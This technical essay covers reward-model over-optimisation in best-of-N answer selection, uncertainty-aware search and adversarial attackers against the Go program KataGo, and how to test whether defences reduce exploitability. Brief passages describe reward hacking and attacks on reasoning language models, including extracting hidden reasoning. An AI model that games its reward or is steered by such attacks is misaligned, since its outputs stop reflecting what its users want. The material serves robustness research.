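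Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with a budget of 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

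Pessimism helped a lot with the weakest reward model and not at all with the two strongest. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They suspect that the difference is small because these answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

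*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) evaluates methods by how often the chosen answer beats an alternative, rather than by average reward. By this measure, Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking. The paper proposes a variant that provably avoids reward hacking, but acknowledges that it may be too conservative in practice.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

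Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also find Huang's method too conservative, because it holds back every rare answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on the generator's typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer is the penalty. This is random network distillation with a reward model in place of the random network, and it worked much better than the ordinary version, which had also failed in the board game Tak.

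The test used a small generator, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the OASST reward model. The penalty network trained only on GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

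The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the answer whose internal activity is easiest to predict. This did best on two of the three benchmarks, so much of the penalty's benefit may come from relying less on a poor reward model. Like other measures of novelty, the penalty also can't catch mistakes the generator typically makes.

### How newer reward models behave

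Yu and colleagues found the same rise and fall on GSM8K with two small, newer reward models from the Skywork-V2 family. But many reward models don't show this pattern over the range that researchers have tested. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation.

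One of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and fall in accuracy, which peaked with two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from. One of these was Nemotron-340B, which lowered it by 7.6 points, so a very large reward model can fail too. Capping the number of answers, N, at a value chosen using a separate set of labelled answers recovered about 9 points on average across the six. Soft best-of-N did about as well.

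The benefit of more training data also holds, and it now has a more exact form. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on Qwen3. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and found that the best gold score reachable by choosing N grew roughly in line with

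$$\sqrt{\ln M}$$

If the gain were exactly proportional to this, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40 per cent. Their theory also implies that the optimisation pressure a reward model can support grows with ln M. A developer with more comparisons can therefore safely draw more answers, but more computing time doesn't make a fixed reward model safer.

The ensemble tests are older and used reward models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the win rates may not carry over to today's reward models. An ensemble of newer models would still miss any error that all its members share.

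Most of Gui's combinations showed no fall, but this is reassuring only for small N. A defect in the top 0.1 per cent of scores affects at most 3 per cent of choices among 32 answers, but up to 63 per cent of choices among 1,000.

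## How much playing strength does caution cost?

With the two strongest reward models, pessimistic selection was slightly less accurate than ordinary best-of-N. Caution has drawbacks in games too, where researchers can measure the lost strength in Elo points. Running extra networks takes computing time. A cautious program may also reject good moves whose value is uncertain, and its safe moves may give the opponent points or time. But some changes that account for uncertainty make a program stronger.

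### Four networks in place of one

At a fixed time per move, using four networks of the same size instead of one cuts the search to a quarter, so the strength lost depends on how much each doubling of search adds. The second row of the table uses the earlier estimate that a 50-fold increase in search adds 834 Elo points. The other rows are derived from Tseng and colleagues' rating estimates, and the first row is for the KataGo network that the cyclic attacker originally beat.

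| Program and range of visits | Elo per doubling | Cost of four networks | Expected score against one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 1 to 4,096 | 199 | 398 | 9% |
| Older KataGo network, 1,600 to 80,000 | 148 | 296 | 15% |
| Vision transformer, 32,768 to 65,536 | 111 | 222 | 22% |

These figures leave out the benefit of averaging four evaluations. To offset the loss in strength, averaging would have to add 220 to 400 Elo points over using a single network's score at the same number of visits.

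Better evaluation may not make up for searching less. KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, a page of release notes from 2020, describes a new 30-block network that was perhaps 140 points stronger than the previous 20-block one at equal visits. At equal computing time it was weaker, at least for searches of a few thousand visits. Judging by its layers and channels, the larger network does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per position. If each doubling of search adds 148 points, searching that much less would lose about 180 points, more than the network gained.

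Other designs need less computation. If the program used all four networks on only one leaf in ten, it would do 1.3 times as much work per leaf and lose about 56 points. If the four evaluators shared most of one network and added only 5 per cent to its computation, the loss would be about 10 points. But the ensemble that needs the least computation is also likely to give the weakest warning of errors, because its members have the most in common.

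### Turning down good moves

A program that subtracts uncertainty from its scores will sometimes reject the better move, as in the earlier example with moves A and B. Giving doubtful candidates extra chances can also hurt results. For example, uncertainty-aware search over reasoning steps lost coverage when it could return only one solution.

Choosing the final move by its lower confidence bound has made Go programs stronger. Leela Zero adopted this rule in version 0.17, and its release notes list it as an improvement without giving an Elo figure. KataGo 1.12.0 made its own version of the rule smoother and extended it to smaller searches, which gave a mild gain at low visit counts.

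The gain makes sense because the rule replaces the choice of the most-visited move, which can be even more conservative. Suppose a search finds a strong move late, and the program subtracts two standard errors from each average:

| Move | Visits | Average | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| B | 200 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| C | 4 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

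Choosing the move with the most visits gives A, because B hasn't had time to accumulate as many. Choosing the highest average gives C, whose average is based on four leaves. Choosing the highest lower bound gives B. However, the standard errors here reflect only how much the leaf scores vary, so they don't include any error that all the leaves under a move share.

According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer found that choosing moves by lower confidence bound improved play in matches but slowed progress in self-play, so KataGo leaves it off during training. This is likely because a program that avoids uncertain moves in self-play collects less data about them, so they stay uncertain. Similarly, informal tests suggested to Wu that some alternatives to the PUCT formula win more matches but can disrupt training.

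### Measured gains from using uncertainty

KataGo's uncertainty-weighted playouts, which give less weight to uncertain leaf scores, were released together with the change that widens exploration where results vary. According to KataGo's documentation, the two changes combined gained about 75 Elo points, enough to win 61 games in 100 against the previous version. Tuning the old version's exploration constant would have gained about 25 of those points.

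The two changes were tested separately in an experimental version of Lc0, an open-source chess program derived from AlphaZero. The weighting gained 20 Elo points in long games. The wider exploration gained about 10 in short games and 5 in long ones. Draws are common in chess and shrink Elo differences, so these figures don't show how much of KataGo's 75-point gain came from each change.

KataGo gained about as much from using the same error estimates optimistically. It trains a second policy that concentrates on positions where the player to move did better than the network expected. The surprise z is the difference between the value found over the next few turns and the network's prediction, divided by the error the network predicted for itself. The training weight is roughly

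$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3(z-1.5)}}$$

plus a similar term for the score in points, with the total capped at 1. Suppose the network predicts 0.60 with an error of 0.10. If the later value is 0.90, z is 3 and this term is 0.99. If the later value is 0.60, it is 0.01.

Using the optimistic policy for both sides in the search adds 40 to 90 Elo points in KataGo and roughly 20 in the experimental Lc0. According to KataGo's documentation, the policy may direct the search towards surprising tactics, which the search can then check. As of June 2023, KataGo did not use this policy in self-play, because nobody knew what would happen if the bias fed back on itself.

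### Why a gain in Elo is no evidence of robustness

Elo ratings come from ordinary games, and by Wu's estimate less than 0.1 per cent of these contain a large, vulnerable ring. Even if fixing KataGo's misjudgement of rings turned every game with such a ring from a loss into a win, its score against the old version would rise only from 50 to 50.1 per cent. That is a gain of 0.7 Elo points, which would take about a million games to detect. Because rings affect the rating so little, a change can add 75 points without fixing the weakness.

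Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer and a small convolutional program by self-play, and both lost more often to the original cyclic attacker as they got stronger.

The KataGo networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked already used lower confidence bounds and uncertainty-weighted playouts in the test games. Lower confidence bounds may have helped a little. When the researchers switched them on partway through one attacker's training, that attacker's win rate fell, presumably because KataGo was playing better. Later attackers trained with them on and still learned to win.

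### Playing safe

A program that is far ahead gives up little by playing safe moves. KataGo's 2020 release notes describe a setting that makes it play a little more solidly when it receives handicap stones. The developer expected this to make KataGo much stronger in such games, but the notes include no measurement. According to the notes, the best setting probably depends on the opponent.

In an even game, a safe choice can waste a chance to win. Chess programs have a setting called contempt, which scores a draw as slightly worse than equality so that the program keeps playing for a win. Stockfish 9 turned contempt on by default. Its developers measured a gain of about 45 Elo points over version 8 in self-play and expected contempt to make the gain larger against other programs. A program that readily accepts draws can seem to play well against a copy of itself but still lose points by drawing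 with weaker opponents.

An opponent can also exploit caution directly. One of the attackers trained by Tseng and colleagues passes on its first few moves. If it is playing Black, KataGo could pass too and win immediately, because White gets extra points for moving second. But a setting called "conservativePass" prevents this, and the attacker goes on to build its ring. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the attacker plays Black, although Tseng and colleagues think training would then have found another cyclic attack.

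Unnecessary defence sometimes helps. Go beginners often hurry to capture stones that are already dead. Tseng and colleagues point out that these captures waste moves but can stop an attacker from using the stones later, and that players lose this accidental protection as they improve.

### KataGo against an exact solver

In some Go endgames, the player who is winning has no spare points to give up for safety. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the program on endgames that an exact solver can solve completely. They started with 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, all of which White can win by half a point. They also used versions of these problems that separate the contested areas more clearly, and positions from games that the solver played out perfectly. The table shows how often KataGo's stronger network chose a winning move.

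| Positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |

KataGo then played out the perfect-game positions against the solver, with 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8 per cent of them. Its mistakes often came from preferring a simple capture to a move worth slightly more, which can lose the game when half a point is at stake.

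More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the stronger network's success rate first rose and then fell. In two positions, they tracked each move's visits, win rate and lower confidence bound during the search. The first position has only one winning move, but after 25,600 visits KataGo was giving almost all its visits to a losing move. The win rates and lower bounds of all the moves stayed below 0.4, so neither measure identified the winning move. In the second position, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one, and the losing moves had high win rates and lower bounds.

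None of the three measures would have saved KataGo in these positions, because the evaluator couldn't distinguish winning moves from losing ones. The study covers only two case studies and includes no games in which each measure was used to choose the moves, so it can't show how the measures rank as general rules.

### Accuracy and robustness

For some problems, no amount of data or computation gives both accuracy and robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019), a paper on image classification, proves this with a simple artificial example in which every item belongs to one of two classes. One strong feature points to the right class 95 per cent of the time, and 10,000 weak features each lean towards it by 0.03 on average, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

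A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If an attacker shifts each of them by 0.06, they all lean the wrong way and accuracy falls to 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack, because such a small shift can't reverse it. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier is wrong at most a fraction δ of the time on ordinary items, then

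$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary items can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack.

Go has no such conflict in principle. A Go attacker can only make legal moves, and the position on the board always contains everything needed to work out the best reply, whereas the attacker in the artificial example makes the evidence misleading. A player who always finds the best reply has an exploitability of zero. Any conflict in a real program comes from limited capacity and computation. If the program uses training games to learn about rings, it has fewer for ordinary fights, and if it uses visits to check a safe-looking group, it has fewer for other moves.

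### Restricted Nash responses

Against a weak opponent, perfect play may win much less than a best response would, as in the earlier Leduc poker example. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured strategies between these extremes in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They assume that the opponent follows a known strategy with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for us. The best strategy under that assumption, called a restricted Nash response, ranges from perfect play at p = 0 to a best response to the known strategy at p = 1.

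In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the known strategy is to play rock every time:

| p | Best strategy | Winnings per round against rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All three equally often | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the possible winnings with one-third of the exploitability. No strategy can win more against a player who always plays rock without being more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues found that in two-player Texas hold'em, restricted Nash responses were much less exploitable than best responses but still exploited the modelled opponent.

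A Go programmer would like a similar curve for the number of standard deviations to subtract, but computing restricted Nash responses requires solving a modified version of the whole game, which is infeasible for Go. The programmer can measure how much strength the program loses in ordinary games at each setting, but can't calculate how much the setting reduces exploitability.

### Strength lost in adversarial training

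Tseng and colleagues tested a defence for the Go program KataGo by retraining it against a series of nine cyclic attackers, mixing those games with ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength. In preliminary tests, making self-play 80 per cent of the data or less often left KataGo considerably weaker against its original version. With 95 per cent or more, it took longer to learn to beat the attacker. They settled on about 90 per cent.

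At 4,096 visits, the final network was 107 Elo points weaker than the original and lost 66 per cent of games to it. At 148 points per doubling of visits, that is like searching about 40 per cent less. Using four full networks would cause a larger loss, before any benefit from averaging. The attackers' games may not have caused the whole loss, because Tseng and colleagues also simplified the self-play settings, for instance by leaving out handicap games and using only one set of rules.

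KataGo's main training run used far fewer attack positions, and its networks continued to improve. At 64 visits, the May 2024 network was about 16 points stronger than the December 2023 network, even though positions from two more attackers had been added to the training between those dates. It might have improved more without them, but with so few such games, any loss of strength was probably small.

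## Do these methods reduce exploitability or only move it?

Wang and colleagues used 20.4 GPU-days to train the attacker that tricked KataGo into passing. After they patched that weakness, their next attacker first beat KataGo, at one visit per move, after 164 GPU-days of training, according to Tseng and colleagues. The patch moved the weakness, because a different exploit now worked, but it also raised the minimum compute needed for a known attack about eightfold.

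### Two hypotheses

If a defence reduces exploitability, the easiest successful attack on the defended program should take much more effort than the easiest one on the original. If the defence only moves the weakness, the new attack should take another form but require about the same effort. Effort is a better measure here than exploitability itself, which is close to all or nothing in Go.

A definition from Tseng and colleagues makes the hypotheses testable. Fix the number of visits the program uses and the win rate that counts as success, say 50 per cent. Let C be the least computation that can train an attacker to reach that win rate without using more computation per move than the program does. The effect of a defence is then

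$$R=\frac{C(\text{defended program})}{C(\text{original program})}$$

R is well above 1 if the defence reduces exploitability and close to 1 if it only moves the weakness. At a win rate of 50 per cent, C can't exceed what was needed to train the program itself, because repeating that training produces an equal opponent.

Nobody can calculate C exactly, because that would require trying every way of training an attacker. Each successful attacker gives only an upper limit on C, so an estimate of R can be too high just because researchers tried harder to break the original program than the defended one.

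### Why results against old attackers can't decide

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' attackers to its training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 per cent to 3, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91 per cent to 0. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the May network. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a larger and more oblong ring. The extra training took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the network.

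The hardened KataGo never lost to the original cyclic attacker, but retraining that attacker with 8 per cent of the computation used for the defence restored its win rate to 92 per cent.

Testing a program against attackers it has trained on is a poor measure of how it will do against new ones. A related problem arises when an uncertainty-aware search is tested against an attacker built to beat plain search, even if it has never trained against that attacker. The uncertainty-aware search will often choose different moves, which can spoil a plan that relies on the moves plain search tends to make. A fall in the attacker's win rate may then mean only that the plan needs adjusting.

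### Training a best response

The right test is to train a new attacker against the defended program, and Timbers and colleagues developed a general method for doing so. Because the defended program is held fixed, the attacker can treat its replies as part of the rules. This leaves a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can in principle solve. In Go, their attacker predicts the program's replies from the program's policy prior, as Wang and colleagues' attackers do.

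An attacker who uses the prior to predict an uncertainty-aware program's moves may get them wrong, because the prior doesn't show how the program will respond to uncertainty in its evaluations. The attacker could instead run the program's full search, including its defense. If that takes too long, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a network to imitate the opponent and using that network in the attacker's search.

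In small games where they could calculate the exact best response, their learned attackers won about 95 per cent or more of what was possible against fairly good opponents. In Go the results depended heavily on how they trained the attacker. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that learned values in different ways. The version that won only 23 per cent of its games against the other seemed less exploitable, because its attacker won about 20 per cent of games while the other version's attacker won about 40 per cent. They then trained attackers against AlphaZero with one visit per move and raised the number of visits in steps to 800. The attackers' win rate rose to around 90 per cent.

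These programs were therefore much more exploitable than results from the first attackers suggested. A researcher who tested only against those attackers might have judged one version robust, when its apparent robustness came mostly from the attacker's poor training.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues applied this kind of test to their own defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Afterwards, they trained two attackers that had played no part in the nine rounds. The table gives training compute in GPU-days and includes the earlier results for comparison.

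| Network | Attacker's starting point | Further training | Total training | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random weights | 2,223 | 2,223 | – | 97% | – |
| May 2024 | Older cyclic attacker | 293 | 3,671 | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Round-eight attacker | 1,005 | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Early non-cyclic attacker | 1,237 | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
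| Nine rounds | Original cyclic attacker | 211 | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | – |

At 512 visits, the defence seems only to have moved the weakness. Someone who already had the original cyclic attacker could adapt it with 211 GPU-days of training, less than a tenth of the compute used to train it originally. The attacker that started from the early non-cyclic one won over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days in total, fewer than the original attacker needed to learn to exploit the original network.

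At 4,096 visits, exploitability does fall. The two new attackers won 4 and 5 per cent of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97 per cent against the original network. The only attacker in the table that beats the nine-round network at this level took 3.3 times as much compute in total as the original one and won less often. But 3.3 isn't a reliable value for R, because the 7,337 GPU-days include all the earlier rounds, and Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved 420 of those days in round four alone. Someone who already had the round-eight attacker would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days.

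The new attackers normally used 600 visits, but they still won more than half their games with 64 visits and some games without search. Their wins against KataGo at 512 visits therefore didn't come merely from searching more than it did.

The nine-round network also recovers from some exploits much faster than from others when it searches more. Converting the win rates into Elo differences gives the program's gain for each doubling of search:

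| Attacker | Range of visits | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From the early non-cyclic attacker | 512 to 4,096 | 268 points |
| From the original cyclic attacker | 512 to 4,096 | 304 points |
| From the round-eight attacker | 4,096 to 65,536 | 30 points |

In ordinary play, doubling the search adds roughly 110 to 200 points, depending on the network and how much search it already uses. More search therefore beats the two new attackers easily but does little against the round-nine one. Tseng and colleagues make a similar comparison using games between KataGo and a copy of itself, and find that the defended networks need more extra search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat the copy.

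The gain at 4,096 visits could also disappear with better attackers. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against large searches. In rounds five, six and eight, the new attackers did badly against the networks they trained on, so those networks looked robust. The round-nine attacker later beat all of those networks, even when the networks searched heavily. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor versions of the exploit.

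Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to defend against the attacks took 282 GPU-days, and training the attackers took 5,114. The defender needed the compute for both, because KataGo couldn't learn from an attack until somebody had found it.

All nine attackers used rings, but they varied what was inside them. One built a very large inner group, others used groups involving ko fights, and the last used a small diamond of stones. A person would see these as the same attack, because the defender only has to capture the inner group, which has few liberties, before the attacker captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this virtually every time. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring but not this general defense, so the next attacker could find another kind that worked.

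### What would an attacker look for in an uncertainty-aware search?

The Go defences changed what the network learned, while ensembles, cautious backups and alarms change how a program uses its evaluations and so give an attacker different targets.

Against an ensemble, an attacker would look for mistakes that all the members share. Suppose one plan in 1,000 fools a single network, and the attacker tries plans at random. If two more networks have the same error rate and their errors are independent, one plan in a billion fools all three, and the attack costs a million times as much. But if a fifth of the plans that fool the first network also fool the other two, one plan in 5,000 works against the whole ensemble. The attack then costs only five times as much:

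$$R\approx\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{the others are fooled}\mid\text{the first is fooled})}$$

A real attacker learns from partial successes and would need fewer tries in either case, so the formula is only a rough guide.

A cautious backup creates an opening even when every evaluation is correct. A program that subtracts k standard deviations from each score prefers a worse move B to a better move A only if

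$$q_A-q_B\le k(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)$$

Suppose that in Go, move A gains 3 points on average with an uncertainty of 4, and move B gains 1 point with an uncertainty of 1. With k = 1, their cautious scores are −1 and 0, so the program plays B and gives up 2 points on average. An attacker who could arrange 20 such choices would gain about 40 points, enough to decide many games. The attacker would do this by starting complicated fights in which the program's best moves also have the most uncertain evaluations.

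The developer can limit this loss by capping the uncertainty. With a cap of 2 points, A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the program plays A. But the cap also limits how far the program can mark down a move that really is dangerous.

If a program searches doubtful positions for longer, an attacker can try to make it spend that extra search on positions that don't need it. Suppose a program has enough time for 320,000 visits in a 200-move game, or 1,600 per move, and uses 16,000 on each position it flags as doubtful. Wrongly flagging fifteen positions early in the game would use 240,000 visits and leave about 430 for each remaining move.

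The same thing can happen within a single move. KataGo explores more widely where leaf scores vary, so several unsettled fights could draw visits away from the one that decides the game. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round network when the network used 512 visits, but 4 per cent when it used 4,096. An attacker that could make seven-eighths of those 4,096 visits irrelevant might recover most of the difference. A program that reserved half its visits for ordinary search would be harder to distract, because false doubt could waste at most the other half.

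None of these openings shows that R is close to 1. Building an irrelevant fight takes moves, and it may give the program a real advantage elsewhere. An attacker might also find it harder to create both a shared mistake and a misleading pattern of doubt than to create either alone. Measuring the difference would require training attackers against the complete program.

### More thinking as defence and as target

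Reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, face a similar problem. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more computation for reasoning. Attacks became less successful, and in many cases their success rate approached zero, even though the models had no special training against them. But there were important exceptions, and the researchers also explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

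Whether more thinking makes a model more robust can depend on what the attacker can see. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also become more robust when they think longer, provided attackers can't see the intermediate steps. When attackers can see them, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. One possible reason is that each extra step is another chance for something the attacker wants to appear. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing it, the attacker would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it in ten steps and an 87 per cent chance in 200.

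Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Wu and Xiang point out that some attacks extract hidden reasoning, and that models which use tools while they reason can still be vulnerable. An uncertainty-aware Go program could leak information in a similar way. If it spends longer on positions where its evaluation is uncertain, an opponent can identify those positions by timing its moves, and could then find the ones where a false alarm wastes the most time.

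*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that thinking longer helps a model most when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data, which would explain why models that are already robust gain the most. Consistent with this, less robust models also began to benefit when the researchers weakened the attack, which moved the inputs closer to their training data.

The Go results partly fit this pattern. With eight times as much search, the nine-round network lost almost no games to the two new attackers. The original network lost most of its games to the original attacker even with ten million visits per move. Training on rings probably helped the network score more of the search's leaves correctly. But the round-nine attacker found rings where the additional search helped much less, so the benefit depends on which attack the program faces.

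### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to compare attackers trained against an uncertainty-aware search with attackers trained against the same search with the uncertainty handling removed. Neither Epistemic MCTS nor the search in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* was tested against an attacker.

The closest evidence comes from the final round of Tseng and colleagues' experiment, although they weren't trying to answer this question. KataGo chose its moves by lower confidence bound throughout that round. After 82 of the 1,005 GPU-days, the researchers also turned on uncertainty-weighted playouts because the attacker was winning more often in training but not improving much in test games, where KataGo used different settings. The attacker adapted and later won 59 per cent of test games at 4,096 visits.

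These two uses of uncertainty didn't make KataGo safe from an attacker that trained against them. They may still have made the attack harder, but it's unclear whether they did. The researchers changed more than 20 other settings at the same time, including how randomly KataGo chose its moves, and didn't train a matching attacker with the uncertainty features off. KataGo's weighting is also a weak test of caution, because it isn't pessimistic.

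### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would keep the network's training fixed and change only how the search uses uncertainty. It could compare four programs with the same computation per move:

1. One network with an ordinary search, which gets the most visits because it has no extra networks to run.
2. An ensemble that uses only the average score.
3. An ensemble with a cautious backup, but with the uncertainty estimates shuffled at random among the leaves.
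4. The same ensemble and backup with the correct estimates.

The first program shows whether the defence works better than using the same computation for more search. The second separates the benefit of averaging from the benefit of using information about where the networks disagree. The third has the same amount of uncertainty as the fourth but puts it in the wrong places, which shows whether the estimates contain useful information or whether changing the program's behaviour is enough to hinder the attacker.

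Researchers would then train several attackers against each program, with the same compute budget and the same schedule of increasing search sizes. Some attackers should start from random weights, some from an early non-cyclic attacker and some from a finished cyclic one, because the starting point can decide which exploit an attacker finds. All should be able to query the networks' scores and uncertainty estimates. The main result would be the least computation any attacker needs to win half its games, measured separately at, say, 512, 4,096 and 65,536 visits.

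The researchers should also replay the losing positions with the uncertainty estimates switched off. If the program then finds a winning move, the attacker was exploiting the defence itself.

| Result for the fourth program | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The cheapest attack costs many times more than against the other three, including with large searches | The defence reduces exploitability |
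| The attack costs about the same as against the first program, and switching off the estimates restores a winning move | The defence moves the weakness into the estimates |
| The attack costs about the same and also works against the first program | The networks share the blind spot, and the defence changes little |
| The attack costs more than against the first program but no more than against the second | Averaging helps, but the use of disagreement doesn't |
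| No attacker beats any of the four programs | The attackers are too weak to test either hypothesis |

The four programs should also play ordinary games against each other. If the cautious program becomes much weaker, a stronger opponent could beat it without any special exploit, which would lower C.

The experiment would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. By the earlier figures, training an attacker from the early non-cyclic one until it wins more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits takes about 336 GPU-days. Training six attackers against each of the four programs would take about 8,100 GPU-days, somewhat more than Tseng and colleagues used for all their rounds. Larger searches would add to this total. Using smaller boards would reduce it, but the experiment could then miss some exploits, because one of the attackers against the nine-round network wins with its usual strategy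 only on boards of 15 × 15 or larger.

Each program needs to be tested with several attackers because luck greatly affects how much compute it takes to train one. Tseng and colleagues spent 1,098 GPU-days adapting an older attacker to the December 2023 network and 293 adapting the same attacker to the May 2024 network, which had received more training against rings. The attacker that took less compute also did better against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35 per cent of games compared with 27 per cent for the other. They attribute the difference mainly to the training schedule and chance. With only one attacker per program, even a fourfold difference in compute could therefore come from the attackers' training instead of the defence.
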